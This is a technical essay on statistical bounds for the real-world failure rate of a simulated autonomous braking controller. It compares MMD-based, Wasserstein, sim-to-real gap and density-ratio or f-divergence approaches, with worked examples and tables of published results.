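The third step covers both ways a simulator can be wrong. If real inputs differ from simulated ones, the weights can shift towards the measurements with the worst outcomes. If the brake model has too much grip, the measured stopping distances differ from the simulated ones whatever the weights. The bench measurements reveal this second kind of error because they record how each real part responds to its inputs. The classifier-based bounds need λ because unlabelled camera frames can't reveal it.

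That step is also the hardest to compute, because it maximizes a quantity that can have many peaks. Reeb and colleagues replace it with an easier problem, a semidefinite program. Its answer is never lower than the true maximum, so the replacement can loosen the bound but can't make it false. In their tests, the answers to 87% of 440 such programs were provably within 1% of the true maximum. The number of variables grows with the square of the number of measurements, which limits the method to about 1,000 measurements per part on ordinary computers.

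### When the result is an upper bound

The search considers only outcomes that someone has measured. If nobody tested the brakes at low temperatures, no choice of weights can represent a cold morning, and the bound may be too low. The validity theorem of Reeb and colleagues therefore has demanding conditions:

- The measured inputs of each part include every input that occurs in real use.
- For a part with random outputs, the engineers know the whole distribution of outputs for each measured input, not just one sample from it.
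- The grid includes every score that occurs.
- The limit on the MMD between simulated and real system inputs is correct.

If the engineers use the two assumptions about the shape of the scores, those must also hold. But the simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because it serves as a fixed reference point from which to measure the real distribution. A poor simulator should loosen the bound without making it false.

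Reeb and colleagues admit that the first two conditions are "so strong that one basically knows all system maps". They also describe a weaker version in which the parts respond continuously to their inputs and the measurements gradually fill the input space. The bound then becomes valid in the limit, but the number of measurements needed to cover a part's inputs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even though the MMD's sampling error doesn't depend on dimension. For example, ten values for each of eight inputs make 100 million combinations.

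A less obvious condition is that each part must behave in the car as it did on the bench. Rain can blur the sensor's view and make the road slippery at the same time. If the brake measurements include only pressure and stopping distance, they can't show that long stopping distances tend to coincide with bad sensor readings. Recording wetness as an input to both parts would fix this case, but as in the friction example, someone has to think of the variable first.

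### Tests on eight functions

Reeb and colleagues tested the method on eight problems built from five mathematical functions that engineers use to compare reliability methods. One of these functions describes water flow through a borehole. Three problems had a single part, and the other five had two to five parts. The researchers set each threshold so that the true failure rate was 1%, which let them check every bound.

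The experiments covered four settings, combining a right or wrong model with right or biased inputs. The wrong models were statistical approximations trained on 100 samples per part. The biased inputs were chosen to move the simulated scores away from the threshold, so that the system looked safer in simulation than in reality. Each problem was run five times in each setting, and each run used 100 measurements per part and 500 simulated trials. The table gives the average bounds.

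| Problem | Right model, right inputs | Wrong model, right inputs | Right model, biased inputs | Wrong model, biased inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borehole, one part | 1.1% | 1.8% | 16.6% | 15.2% |
| Branin, one part | 20.0% | 18.9% | 92.7% | 93.4% |
| Four Branch, one part | 23.1% | 22.1% | 22.7% | 22.0% |
| Chained Solvers, two parts | 14.9% | 15.2% | 26.4% | 26.7% |
| Borehole, five parts | 8.9% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 15.9% |
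| Branin, three parts | 17.9% | 16.6% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Four Branch, four parts | 36.4% | 35.8% | 35.8% | 35.4% |
| Controlled Solvers, four parts | 10.4% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 13.5% |

They compared the method with two others. The first was the 95% Clopper–Pearson limit from the simulated trials alone. The second trained another model of each part on the measurements and used that model's disagreement with the simulator as a safety margin. The next table shows how often each method gave a false bound (one below 1%) in the 40 runs per setting.

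| Method | Right model, right inputs | Wrong model, right inputs | Right model, biased inputs | Wrong model, biased inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD passed between parts | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clopper–Pearson limit | 0% | 22.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Second model of each part | 17.5% | 27.5% | 70% | 75% |

The Clopper–Pearson limit failed because it accounts only for sampling error within the simulator. On some problems with biased inputs, it was 0.60% in all five runs, the limit for 500 trials without a failure. Even at a 99% confidence level, 47.5% of the bounds were false when the model was right but the inputs were biased.

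The MMD method's low count of false bounds is only weak evidence that it is reliable. The true failure rate was always 1%, so a method that always gave a bound of 50% would have been right in all 160 runs. Bounds close to the true rate are a better test, and the method was fragile there. Both of its false bounds came from the five runs of the one-part borehole problem with the right model and right inputs. For the same problem with the wrong model, the published average and spread imply that four of the five bounds were barely above 1%.

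Reeb and colleagues attribute the two false bounds to having too few measurements, but their choice of kernel widths may also have contributed. They picked the widths that gave the lowest final bound in the setting with the right model and right inputs, then used the same widths in the other three settings. Any fixed width gives a valid bound under the theorem's conditions, but when data are limited, choosing the width that gives the lowest result makes the bound more likely to be too low. A reviewer should ask the engineers to choose the widths on one set of measurements and calculate the bound on another.

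A better simulator wouldn't solve the problem of loose bounds. In the first column, where the model is exact and the inputs are right, seven of the eight average bounds were still between 8.9% and 36.4%. For the Four Branch problems, getting the model or the inputs wrong hardly changed the result. Most of the excess there comes from the small samples and the worst-case search, not from differences between simulation and reality.

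### What a loose bound can support

Reeb and colleagues say that their bounds are larger than safety-critical applications typically allow, but suggest using them as a safeguard before an expensive phase of real-world testing. For example, a team might require a bound below 30% before it lets a prototype onto a closed track with a safety driver. The check would guard against a gross design error, but a failed check would be weak evidence of one, because the method gave bounds of around 90% for systems that fail 1% of the time on the Branin problems with biased inputs.

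Direct testing can quickly give similar bounds once the system exists. Fourteen real runs without a failure put q below 20% at 95% confidence, and 29 put it below 10%. The calculation is therefore most useful before the parts are assembled, or when even a few failures would be dangerous.

The other proposed use is for a product already on the market in which one part changes, such as a sensor or the control software. Engineers could then measure only the new part and reuse their data on the others. This would save a lot of testing, but if the bound were 20% both before and after the change, they couldn't tell from it whether the failure rate had doubled from 1% to 2%.

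### Feedback and rare failures

The method requires signals to flow in one direction, from earlier parts to later ones. But in a car that adjusts its brakes 20 times a second, the brakes affect the next sensor reading, which affects the next brake command. Engineers could treat the whole loop as one part, but they would have to run the real car to measure it, which the method is supposed to avoid. They could also include a separate copy of each part for every time step, but in a one-minute run the worst-case allowance would pass through 1,200 copies of each part. Reeb and colleagues suggest replacing single signals with numerical summaries of whole time series, and leave this and high-dimensional inputs to future work.

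No later publication appears to extend their method directly or test it on a physical system. The closest work on feedback is Zhu's *Propagating Kernel Ambiguity Sets in Nonlinear Data-driven Dynamics Models* (2023). Zhu learns from data how a random process evolves and calculates an MMD radius around the predicted distribution at each time step. The radius depends on the learned model's one-step error and on how much the model can magnify errors from earlier steps. Over a long run, even slight magnification at each step can make the radius very large. Zhu estimates the radii with a bootstrap and doesn't convert them into failure rates. The data must also come from the process of interest, which for a car means real driving.

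Rates far below 1% are impractical to establish for a different reason, which is the number of trials required. A target of 1 in a million requires a final MMD below about 0.0000014, and by the sampling formula, establishing a radius that small would take about 6 trillion trials. Tests with 100 measurements per part and a true failure rate of 1% don't show how the method would perform at such low rates.

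Other recent methods combine guarantees for separate parts without a kernel. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses models that predict a range of outputs for each part, and counts a miss whenever the measured output falls outside that range. The probability that any part misses is at most the sum of the parts' miss probabilities, even if the misses are related. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, uses the same rule. If two parts each meet their specifications with probability 0.999, both do so with probability at least 0.998. Multiplying the probabilities requires the parts to fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows that when redundant parts tend to fail together, multiplying understates the chance that they all fail.

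The sum rule needs far less data than the MMD. Suppose a car has three parts and cannot fail while all three stay within their predicted ranges. If each part goes through about 12,300 tests without leaving its range, the car's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. But the test inputs must follow the distribution that each part receives inside the real car. Bench tests rarely achieve this, and engineers cannot check it directly without real runs of the assembled car.

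## Wasserstein distance and simulated near misses

In the earlier example, every simulated car stops a millimetre short of the obstacle and every real car would hit it, but adding the MMD to the simulated failure rate did not reveal the danger. An engineer would spot it at once, because the simulator is wrong by two millimetres and the simulated cars have only one to spare. The Wasserstein distance makes this reasoning exact. It measures the simulator's error in physical units such as centimetres, and the resulting bound counts simulated near misses as well as failures.

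### Pairing simulated runs with real ones

The definition uses an imaginary pairing. Match every simulated run X with a real run Y, so that the simulated runs follow P and the real runs follow Q, and write d(X, Y) for the distance between the two runs in a pair. Many pairings are possible, and each Wasserstein distance uses the best one:

W1 = smallest possible average of d(X, Y)

W2 = smallest possible root mean square of d(X, Y)

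W∞ = smallest possible maximum of d(X, Y)

The Wasserstein distance requires a definition of the distance between two runs. For the braking controller, a suitable choice is the largest difference between the car's positions in the two runs at any moment. A run in which the simulated car stops 40 centimetres short of the obstacle is then at least 40 centimetres from every run that ends in a collision. Distances between full states are harder to interpret because they combine metres with metres per second, and changing the units changes the result.

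Now choose a margin r, and call a simulated run a near miss if it lies less than r from some failed run. Simulated failures count as near misses too. If the real run in a pair fails, then either its simulated partner is a near miss or the two runs are at least r apart. At most a share W1/r of the pairs can be that far apart, since a larger share would push the average distance above W1. Therefore, for any r,

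q ≤ P(less than r from failure) + W1/r

The same argument works for squared distances, so W2 gives a bound with (W2/r)² in place of W1/r. With W∞, the extra term disappears when r exceeds W∞, because no pair is that far apart.

Suppose 0.1% of simulated runs come within 0.5 metres of a collision, and the distance between simulator and road is 1 centimetre.

| Distance equal to 1 cm | Added term | Bound on q |
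|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.01/0.5 = 2% | 2.1% |
| W2 | (0.01/0.5)² = 0.04% | 0.14% |
| W∞ | 0 | 0.1% |

The bounds differ because the same 1 centimetre is a stronger assumption in each successive row. Imagine that every simulated car stops 50 centimetres short of the obstacle, and that 98% of real cars do the same while 2% hit it. The average error, and therefore W1, is 1 centimetre, but W2 is about 7 centimetres and W∞ is 50. A W1 limit allows a few runs to go badly wrong if the rest are accurate. Gim, Yang and Kim (2026) point out in *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* that one can move a share 1/n of the probability by n times the permitted distance, for any n, and stay within the limit. A reviewer who reads of "a gap of 1 centimetre" therefore needs to know which distance the engineers mean.

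The added term depends on the ratio of the distance to the margin, so even a small distance can make the term large if the margin is also small. Pantazis and Chong (2026) prove a bound of this form for whole paths in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*. They used 1,000 simulated paths to estimate regions that should contain a system's state at each of 25 time steps, and counted a path as a failure if it left its region at any step. To create a margin, they fitted the regions to paths perturbed by up to r. They then drew 3,000 test paths from a slightly different distribution, with W1 at most 0.0243. The share of test paths that left the regions stayed below the bound for each of the three region shapes they tried. But if r was 0.03, as in their other experiment, the term W1/r alone adds 0.81 to the bound.

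### The exact worst case

The near-miss bound is easy to prove but often loose. Blanchet and Murthy (2019), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, derived the highest failure rate of any distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of P. The calculation ranks the simulated runs by their distance from failure and moves the nearest ones into failure first. Each move adds the run's probability times the distance moved to a running total, and the moves stop when the total reaches the permitted W1. The worst-case failure rate is the share of runs moved plus the share that had already failed. For W2, the calculation uses the squared distance, and the limit on the total is W2².

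Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control*, state the corresponding formula for W2 and other even orders. For W1 it reads

worst q = smallest value, over all r, of W1/r + average under P of max(0, 1 − d/r)

where d is now the distance from a simulated run to the nearest failure. This is the near-miss bound with partial counting. A run at the edge of the margin hardly counts, whereas a run that barely avoids contact counts almost as a failure.

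Suppose the simulated clearances, the gaps left between car and obstacle, are spread evenly from 0 to 2 metres. No simulated car crashes, so p is 0. The nearest 10% of runs have clearances of up to 20 centimetres, with an average of 10. Reducing all of these clearances to 0 shifts the distribution by a W1 distance of 0.1 × 10 = 1 centimetre, so a W1 radius of 1 centimetre allows a real failure rate of 10%. The near-miss bound is lowest at a margin of about 14 centimetres, where it gives 14%.

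| Distance | Worst failure rate for a radius of 1 cm | Radius needed for a worst rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 10% | 0.001 mm |
| W2 | 4.2% | 0.037 mm |
| W∞ | 0.5% | 2 mm |

No car simulator is accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre. The requirement is so strict because this controller often comes close to the obstacle. If it stayed at least 50 centimetres away in every simulated run, the permitted radii for the same target would rise to 0.5 millimetres for W1, 1.6 centimetres for W2 and just under 50 centimetres for W∞. Engineers can therefore lower the bound by making the controller more cautious, without improving the simulator. They still have to show that near misses are rare. If 1,000 simulated runs contain none, the near-miss rate in simulation is below 0.3% at 95% confidence.

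The example also shows an advantage of Wasserstein balls over ambiguity sets built from density ratios. A Wasserstein ball is the set of all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of P. It includes failures that have probability zero in the simulator if some simulated runs come close enough to them, while sets built from density ratios cannot include such failures.

The W∞ ball also gives a tight bound under the friction error of 0.001 that made total variation useless for comparing rollouts. In the version of that example with varying speeds, we can pair each simulated run with the real run that starts at the same speed. The two cars are never more than 4.2 centimetres apart, so W∞ is at most 4.2 centimetres. In simulation, 14.72% of cars hit the obstacle or stop within that distance of it, which is an upper bound on the real failure rate of 14.70%. The average gap under the same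 pairing is 2.4 centimetres, and a W1 ball of that radius allows a failure rate of about 19%.

This success depends on knowing that the friction error is 0.001. If a few of the real roads are icy, some cars slide over 100 metres further than in simulation, and the W∞ bound becomes useless. Even W1 is 2 metres if 2% of cars slide 100 metres further. Part of that increase is avoidable, because how far a car would have slid beyond the point of impact doesn't affect whether it crashed. An assessor can instead compare clearances, set to zero for every crash and capped at, say, 2 metres. Truncating a score in this way never increases a Wasserstein distance, because it never moves two values further apart.

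### Estimating the radius from samples

All of these calculations need an upper limit on the distance between P and Q. The most direct way to get one is to sample real runs, but the number of runs required grows very quickly as more detail is compared. In *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance*, Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti (2026) explain that if nothing else is known about the distribution, the error after N samples in d dimensions shrinks no faster than about N to the power −1/d. If each trial is described by 50 numbers, halving the error takes about 10¹⁵ times as many samples.

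Their own method adapts to the data. They group one set of samples into clusters and use a second set to calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each cluster's region. They then search for the distribution that agrees with all of the intervals and lies as far as possible from the clustered data. If the data are concentrated in a few small regions, this distance can be much smaller than the standard limit. They compared the two limits on three collections of real data, scaled to fit in a unit cube. The table gives the limits on W2, and its last column gives the length of the cube's diagonal, which W2 cannot exceed.

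| Data | Dimensions | Samples | Standard limit | New limit | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions measurements | 11 | 31,733 | 2.96 | 0.76 | 3.3 |
| Particle detector (MiniBooNE) | 50 | 125,064 | 11.77 | 0.53 | 7.1 |
| Eye scans (OCTMNIST) | 784 | 92,477 | 58.87 | 6.92 | 28 |

Two of the standard limits are larger than the largest possible distance, so they contain no information. The new limits are much smaller but still too large for a safety case. In the detector example, even if every failure lay at the opposite corner of the cube from every simulated trial, the term (W2/r)² would be (0.53/7.1)², or 0.56%, which is more than five times a target of 1 in 1,000. These limits also cover only the sampling error in the real data, so an assessor must still add the distance between the real and simulated samples.

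The method also requires independent samples and a known range for every coordinate. The range assumption matters because a single run far outside the range can greatly change the distance.

Comparing a single score avoids the problem of dimension. To find W1 for stopping distances or clearances, sort the simulated and real values and pair them in order. The result equals the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. For a score with a range of length L, W1 is therefore at most L times the largest gap between the curves, which is the two-sided version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. A standard inequality, named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, limits the sampling error of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance after m real runs to

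√[ln(2/δ) / 2m]

with probability 1 − δ. For clearances between 0 and 2 metres, bringing the sampling error in W1 down to 1 centimetre at 95% confidence takes about 74,000 real runs by this formula. In the example with evenly spread clearances, a radius of 1 centimetre gives a bound of 10%, which 29 real runs without a failure would also establish.

Sharper formulas would reduce the 74,000. But by the rule of three, a radius based only on m successful real runs must still allow for a failure rate of about 3/m. A Wasserstein bound can therefore improve on counting failures only if the radius is based partly on other knowledge, such as the physics of the vehicle or the design of its controller.

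### Radii from the design of the controller

An adaptive controller can supply such knowledge by keeping the real system close to its model, rather than measuring how far the two differ. In L1-adaptive control, a computer on the vehicle continuously predicts the state, attributes any prediction error to an unknown disturbance, and adjusts the control input to cancel that disturbance. A filter removes rapid changes from the adjustment so that they do not destabilise the vehicle.

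*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* (Gahlawat, Khatana et al., 2025) uses this method because a running controller cannot estimate the distribution of its own state from samples. The controller observes only one draw at each moment, and then the distribution changes. The method provides a fixed radius that holds at all times and requires no samples from the real distribution. This avoids the accumulation of errors over time steps that made transition-level bounds so demanding.

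The guarantee assumes that the known part of the real system is linear and that the unknown forces act through the same channels as the control input, so that the controller can cancel them. Engineers must also know limits on how large these forces can become and how quickly they change with the state. Simulation cannot provide these limits, because they describe what the simulator leaves out. A car on ice violates the assumption about channels, since pressing the brake harder no longer slows it more. Hakobyan and colleagues leave for future work the disturbances that the input cannot cancel.

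Their own system combines the adaptive controller with a planner that must keep the probability of a collision below 5% at each planned moment, for every distribution in the Wasserstein ball. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring the squared clearance, averaged over the nearest share β of the predicted cases, to be at least ρ²/β, where ρ is the ball's radius in W2 and β is the tolerated collision rate. For a radius of 0.04 and a rate of 5%, the nearest 5% of cases need a root-mean-square clearance of about 0.18. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the nearest 0.1% would require about 1.3. The planner adds a second radius for the positions of moving obstacles, which it estimates from sensor samples.

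The system was tested on a simulated robot that followed four paths among moving obstacles, with 100 runs per path. A second simulation with unmodelled forces stood in for the real world. Collisions, numerical breakdowns and cases where the planner found no acceptable plan counted as failures.

| Path | Radius | Failures with the planner alone | Failures with adaptive control added |
|---|---|---|---|
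| Figure of eight | 0.04 | 24% | 0% |
| Circle | 0.02 | 86% | 0% |
| Lissajous curve | 0.04 | 8% | 0% |
| Spiral | 0.04 | 44% | 1% |

The improvement is large and shows how little a robust planner achieves when its ball does not contain the true distribution. The test is weaker evidence for the guarantee itself. Hakobyan and colleagues tuned the certified radii to balance caution and performance, so the proof does not necessarily cover the values in the table. A hundred runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 3%, at 95% confidence. The 5% limit also applies to each planned moment separately. Over 20 moments the limits add up to 100%, so the guarantee does not usefully limit the risk over a whole journey.

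In *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) bound the failure probability of a whole run. They place a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of the disturbance at each time step, and calculate the controller's chance of staying safe if an opponent picks a new distribution from the ball at every step. This covers disturbances that change during a run. If the true distribution is unknown but fixed, the bound is more pessimistic than necessary, which they accept because the exact calculation would be intractable. The method takes the ball's radius as an input, which must be justified separately.

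### Disagreement between simulators

Another approach estimates the radius from several simulators. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, train robot controllers in simulators with randomly varied physical properties, and limit a "cost" such as the total number of unsafe steps, with later steps counting less. They prove that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus

[γL / (1 − γ)] × average W1 between simulated and real next states

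γ is the discount factor, which gives each later step less weight, and L is the rate at which the expected future cost in reality changes with the state. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99L, so an average error of 1 millimetre per step has the same effect as a single error of about 10 centimetres.

Both L and the distance to reality are unknown without real data. As and colleagues therefore replace the whole term with a constant times the variance of the simulators' predictions for the next state, which discourages the controller from entering states where the simulators disagree. They report that controllers trained this way stayed within their safety limits on two physical robots. However, agreement among simulators gives an assessor only weak evidence that they are right. If none includes ice, they will all agree about braking on an icy road and all be wrong. The proof excludes this case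 by assuming that the mismatch with reality is bounded and that the constant is large enough, but simulated data cannot confirm either assumption.

### Bounding the gap on every path

If engineers can show that a real run always stays within a distance ε of its simulated counterpart, they have a W∞ bound of ε. The real failure rate is then at most the share of simulated runs that come within ε of failure, with no added term. Several groups have measured gaps for this purpose, but most published gaps cover a single time step, and some do not involve a real system.

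Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, compared a simple model of a steerable vehicle with real robots, both the small wheeled ones at Georgia Tech's Robotarium test facility and a four-legged one. In each trial they sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and recorded the difference between its next state and the model's prediction. They took the largest difference in N trials as the gap. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, a new trial of the same kind stays within that gap with probability at least 1 − ε.

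For the Robotarium, 600 trials gave a gap of 0.198, which holds for at least 99.5% of steps at 95% confidence. A larger set of 2,400 trials agreed. For the four-legged robot, the corresponding figure from 100 trials was 97% of steps. The Robotarium gap is large for a step of 0.033 seconds. In that time the model robot moves at most 7 millimetres and turns at most 0.10 radians, so the gap, which combines metres and radians, is almost twice the largest movement the model predicts.

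A gap that holds for 99.5% of steps is not a W∞ bound. The simulated tests lasted up to 200 steps, and if the exceptions were independent, about 63% of 200-step runs would contain at least one. The 99.5% figure also comes from trials with random positions and commands, which may not resemble the situations the finished controller creates.

Akella and colleagues then added a random disturbance, no larger than the gap, to every step of the simulation. They looked for controllers that succeeded in at least 99% of random scenarios, at 95% confidence. Random disturbances are a milder test than the worst case because they partly cancel. If a robot pulls to the left by the same amount at every step and its controller doesn't correct this, its total error after 200 steps is about 14 times the typical total of independent errors of the same size.

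Without any tuning on the hardware, the selected controllers succeeded in all 40 runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the four-legged robot. These results are encouraging, but by themselves they only show that the real failure rates are below 7% and 26% respectively, at 95% confidence. That isn't enough to confirm a success rate of 99%.

Later work replaces the single number with a simulation-gap function, which gives a separate limit for each state and command. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap introduced this function in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024). They compare predictions at a grid of states, fit a function that lies above all the observed differences, and add an allowance for the states in between. The allowance is the grid spacing times a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how quickly the differences and the fitted function can change. They claim a formal guarantee in the abstract,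 but they estimate the Lipschitz constants from data, and an estimate that is too low makes the limit too low.

*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) models the gap between simulation and reality with a neural network instead of a formula chosen in advance. In the paper's test with a wheeled robot, the fitted gap in one direction was at most 0.11 metres per step, but the allowance for unsampled states added at least 0.17 metres.

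Despite their titles, both papers measure the difference between a mathematical model and a simulator such as Gazebo or PyBullet, and assume that the simulator is close to reality. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) does the same, and extends the method to simulators with random noise.

| Work | What it compares | What the gap covers |
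|---|---|---|
| Akella and colleagues, 2022 | A simple model and two kinds of physical robot | One step, for 99.5% or 97% of sampled cases |
| Sangeerth and colleagues, 2024 | A mathematical model and a simulator | One step, for every state and command |
| Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025 | A mathematical model and a simulator | One step, for every state and command |
| Sangeerth and colleagues, 2026 | A mathematical model and a noisy simulator | The average next state only |

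The 2026 experiments show that a controller can cause collisions when the gap measurement behind it ignores randomness. A controller designed with the 2024 method hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 Gazebo runs from the same starting point. A controller designed with the new gap function had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

The theory limits only the average next state, so it does not explain that second result. A robot's average path can run down the middle of a corridor even if half of its runs hit the left wall and half hit the right. The guarantee of about 96% is the confidence that the gap limits hold, not the probability that a run avoids collisions. The controller may have succeeded because its margins were wide. The published gap function allows a position error of about 11 centimetres per step, while the robot moves at most 1 centimetre per step.

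To use one of these functions in a bound on q, an assessor would have to replace the simulator's predictions with measurements from the real system, which the 2026 paper lists as future work. The grid would make these measurements slow. For the 2026 wheeled robot, the researchers repeated each combination of starting state and command 1,000 times, which took 8.7 hours on a computer. A physical robot would have to return to each starting state before every repetition.

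## Limits on density ratios and f-divergences

Most of the bounds so far add a discrepancy term D to the simulated failure rate p, so they never fall below D, however rarely the controller fails in simulation. A limit on the density ratio multiplies p instead. The density ratio w(x) is how many times likelier a trial x is on the road than in the simulator. If w never exceeds some number β, then no event is more than β times likelier on the road, and so

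q ≤ βp

With β = 2, a controller that fails once in a million simulated runs fails at most twice in a million real ones.

### What the ratio has to cover

Multiply the simulated probability of each failing trial by its density ratio, add up the results, and the total is the real failure rate. In other words,

q = p × average of w over simulated failures

provided that the simulator can produce every real failure. Only failing trials matter in this equation. A simulator that makes quiet motorway driving ten times too rare does no harm if the controller never fails there. But engineers whose controller has a clean simulated record don't know where its failures lie, so they need a β that covers every trial.

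They also don't know p, so they have to replace it with an upper confidence limit. If β = 10, a target of 1 in a million requires p to be below 1 in 10 million, and showing this takes about 30 million simulated runs without a failure. That is feasible with enough computing time, and the calculation needs no real trials apart from any used to justify β.

That justification gets harder as trials get longer, because density ratios multiply from step to step. To keep β at 2 over a one-minute rollout of 1,200 steps, no transition can be over 0.058% more likely on the road than in the simulator. Comparing the distributions of scores instead of whole rollouts can lower β and never raises it, because the ratio for a score is an average of the ratios for the rollouts that produce it.

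β can reach 2 even between two sets of real data. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites a project that rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Error rates rose by 50% to 100%, so β was at least 1.5 to 2 between the original and rebuilt sets. A team that claims β = 2 for a simulator is therefore claiming that rendered scenes match the road about as well as one set of photographs matches another.

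### The worst case over an f-divergence ball

A single extreme trial determines β, even if it almost never happens. An f-divergence takes an average over all trials:

D_f = average under P of f(w)

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(w) = w ln w gives the KL divergence, (w − 1)² gives chi-squared, and ½|w − 1| gives total variation. Cauchois and colleagues put a factor of ½ in chi-squared, so their radius of 0.1 is a radius of 0.2 here.

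Suppose an assessor accepts that the divergence is at most ρ. The highest failure rate that this allows follows from reducing every trial to one of two outcomes, fail or pass:

1. Among simulated failures the average of w is q/p. Among simulated passes it is (1 − q)/(1 − p).
2. Because f is convex, replacing w in each group by the group's average cannot raise the average of f. Therefore p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D_f ≤ ρ.
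3. The left-hand side grows as q rises above p. The largest q that keeps it at or below ρ is therefore an upper bound on the real failure rate.

No smaller bound holds for every distribution in the ball, because one of them has a failure rate of exactly q. It is the simulated distribution with the probability of every failing trial multiplied by q/p and that of every passing trial multiplied by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The density ratio is constant within each group, so step 2 is exact and the divergence is exactly ρ. Cauchois and colleagues use the same reduction to find worst-case percentiles of a score.

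The bound depends only on p and ρ, so it is as easy to calculate for an hour of video as for a single speed reading. It is p + ρ for total variation and p + √(ρp(1 − p)) for chi-squared. KL has no such formula, but a computer can find the bound almost instantly by numerical search.

| Assumed limit | Worst q if p is 1 in 10,000 | Worst q if p is 1 in a million | Limit needed for q ≤ 1 in 1,000 if p is 1 in a million |
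|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation 0.01 | 1.01% | 1.00% | 0.001 |
| Chi-squared 0.1 | 0.33% | 0.032% | 1.0 |
| KL 0.1 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.0059 |
| Density ratio β = 2 | 0.02% | 0.0002% | 1,000 |

The four limits don't allow equivalent amounts of difference between the distributions, so the table doesn't show that the density ratio is the best choice. A distribution that satisfies β = 2 can have a total variation of 0.5, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.69, all far outside the other three limits. The total variation limit, meanwhile, allows a distribution that makes failures 101 times as likely when p is 1 in 10,000. A reviewer should ask which limit the engineers can defend, even if another limit gives a lower number.

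The table shows how much the worst case improves with more simulation. Lowering p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean runs instead of 30,000. This reduces the worst case by a factor of 100 for the density ratio and about 10 for chi-squared. For KL it falls only by about half, because the bound depends on the logarithm of p, and for total variation it hardly changes.

### Events that the simulator never produces

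All of this assumes that the simulator can produce whatever happens on the road. If the simulator has no ice, as in an earlier example, the density ratio of an icy trial is a positive number divided by zero, so β is infinite. KL and chi-squared are infinite too, even if only one road trial in a billion is icy.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a 2024 survey of methods that plan for the worst distribution in a set, gives the general rule. If f(w) grows faster than in proportion to w, as it does for KL and chi-squared, the divergence is finite only when every event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. For total variation, f(w) grows in proportion to w, so the divergence is always finite. A 2019 review with the same title uses the word "popping" for a scenario that has zero probability in the nominal distribution but positive probability in the worst case.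 A KL ball excludes such scenarios, so an assessor who accepts a KL radius of 0.1 also implicitly accepts that the road contains nothing the simulator can't produce.

Small errors in the physics can break this condition. In the earlier friction example with varying speeds, no simulated car needs more than 29.08 metres to stop, but 0.14% of real cars do. So β, KL and chi-squared are infinite even when the assessor compares only stopping distances, although the total variation between them is 0.0014. If the assessor compares only whether the car stops within 25 metres, the ratio of the failure rates is 1.009.

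The chi-squared divergence can become very large when each trial has many measurements, even if the simulation can produce every real outcome. Suppose each measurement is normally distributed in both simulation and reality, and the real mean differs from the simulated one by a tenth of a standard deviation. With ten independent measurements per trial, the chi-squared divergence is 0.105, about the value in the table. With 1,000, it is about 22,000. The largest density ratio is infinite even for one measurement, because w grows without bound in one tail of the distribution.

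An unsimulated event can also be an input that occurs in the simulator followed by an outcome that never follows it there. In the earlier example of a tyre model with too much grip, the input distributions match exactly, but a collision after an approach at 60 km/h from 30 metres has probability zero in the simulator. Recorded speeds and distances alone would suggest β = 1.

### A separate allowance for unsimulated events

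The most direct reply is to treat unsimulated events separately. Let η be the real probability of all trials that the simulator cannot produce, and let β limit the density ratio for the rest. Counting every unsimulated trial as a failure gives

q ≤ βp + η

This bound holds even with ice on the road, but like the additive bounds, it can't go below η. For a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the assessor might allow half of that for η. Showing that η is below 0.0005 at 95% confidence takes about 6,000 independent real trials, if none of them falls outside what the simulator can produce. For a target of 1 in a million, it would take about 6 million.

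Unlike counts of real failures, these trials don't have to involve the controller. Any driver's recordings show how often roads are icy. But someone has to decide whether the simulator could have produced a given recording. It could never have produced a real camera image, because no rendered image matches a photograph in every pixel, so η is 1. If recordings are instead described by a few conditions, such as speed, distance and wetness, the simulator usually could have produced them, but loose gravel is then counted as an ordinary dry road. Recordings from other drivers also can't show when familiar inputs lead to new outcomes. Only real runs of the controller can show that, and they also show its failures directly.

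Engineers can reduce η by adding the missing conditions to the simulator or by restricting where the car may drive. A car that does not drive itself below 3°C will meet far less ice, although its thermometer may be wrong and some cold patches will remain.

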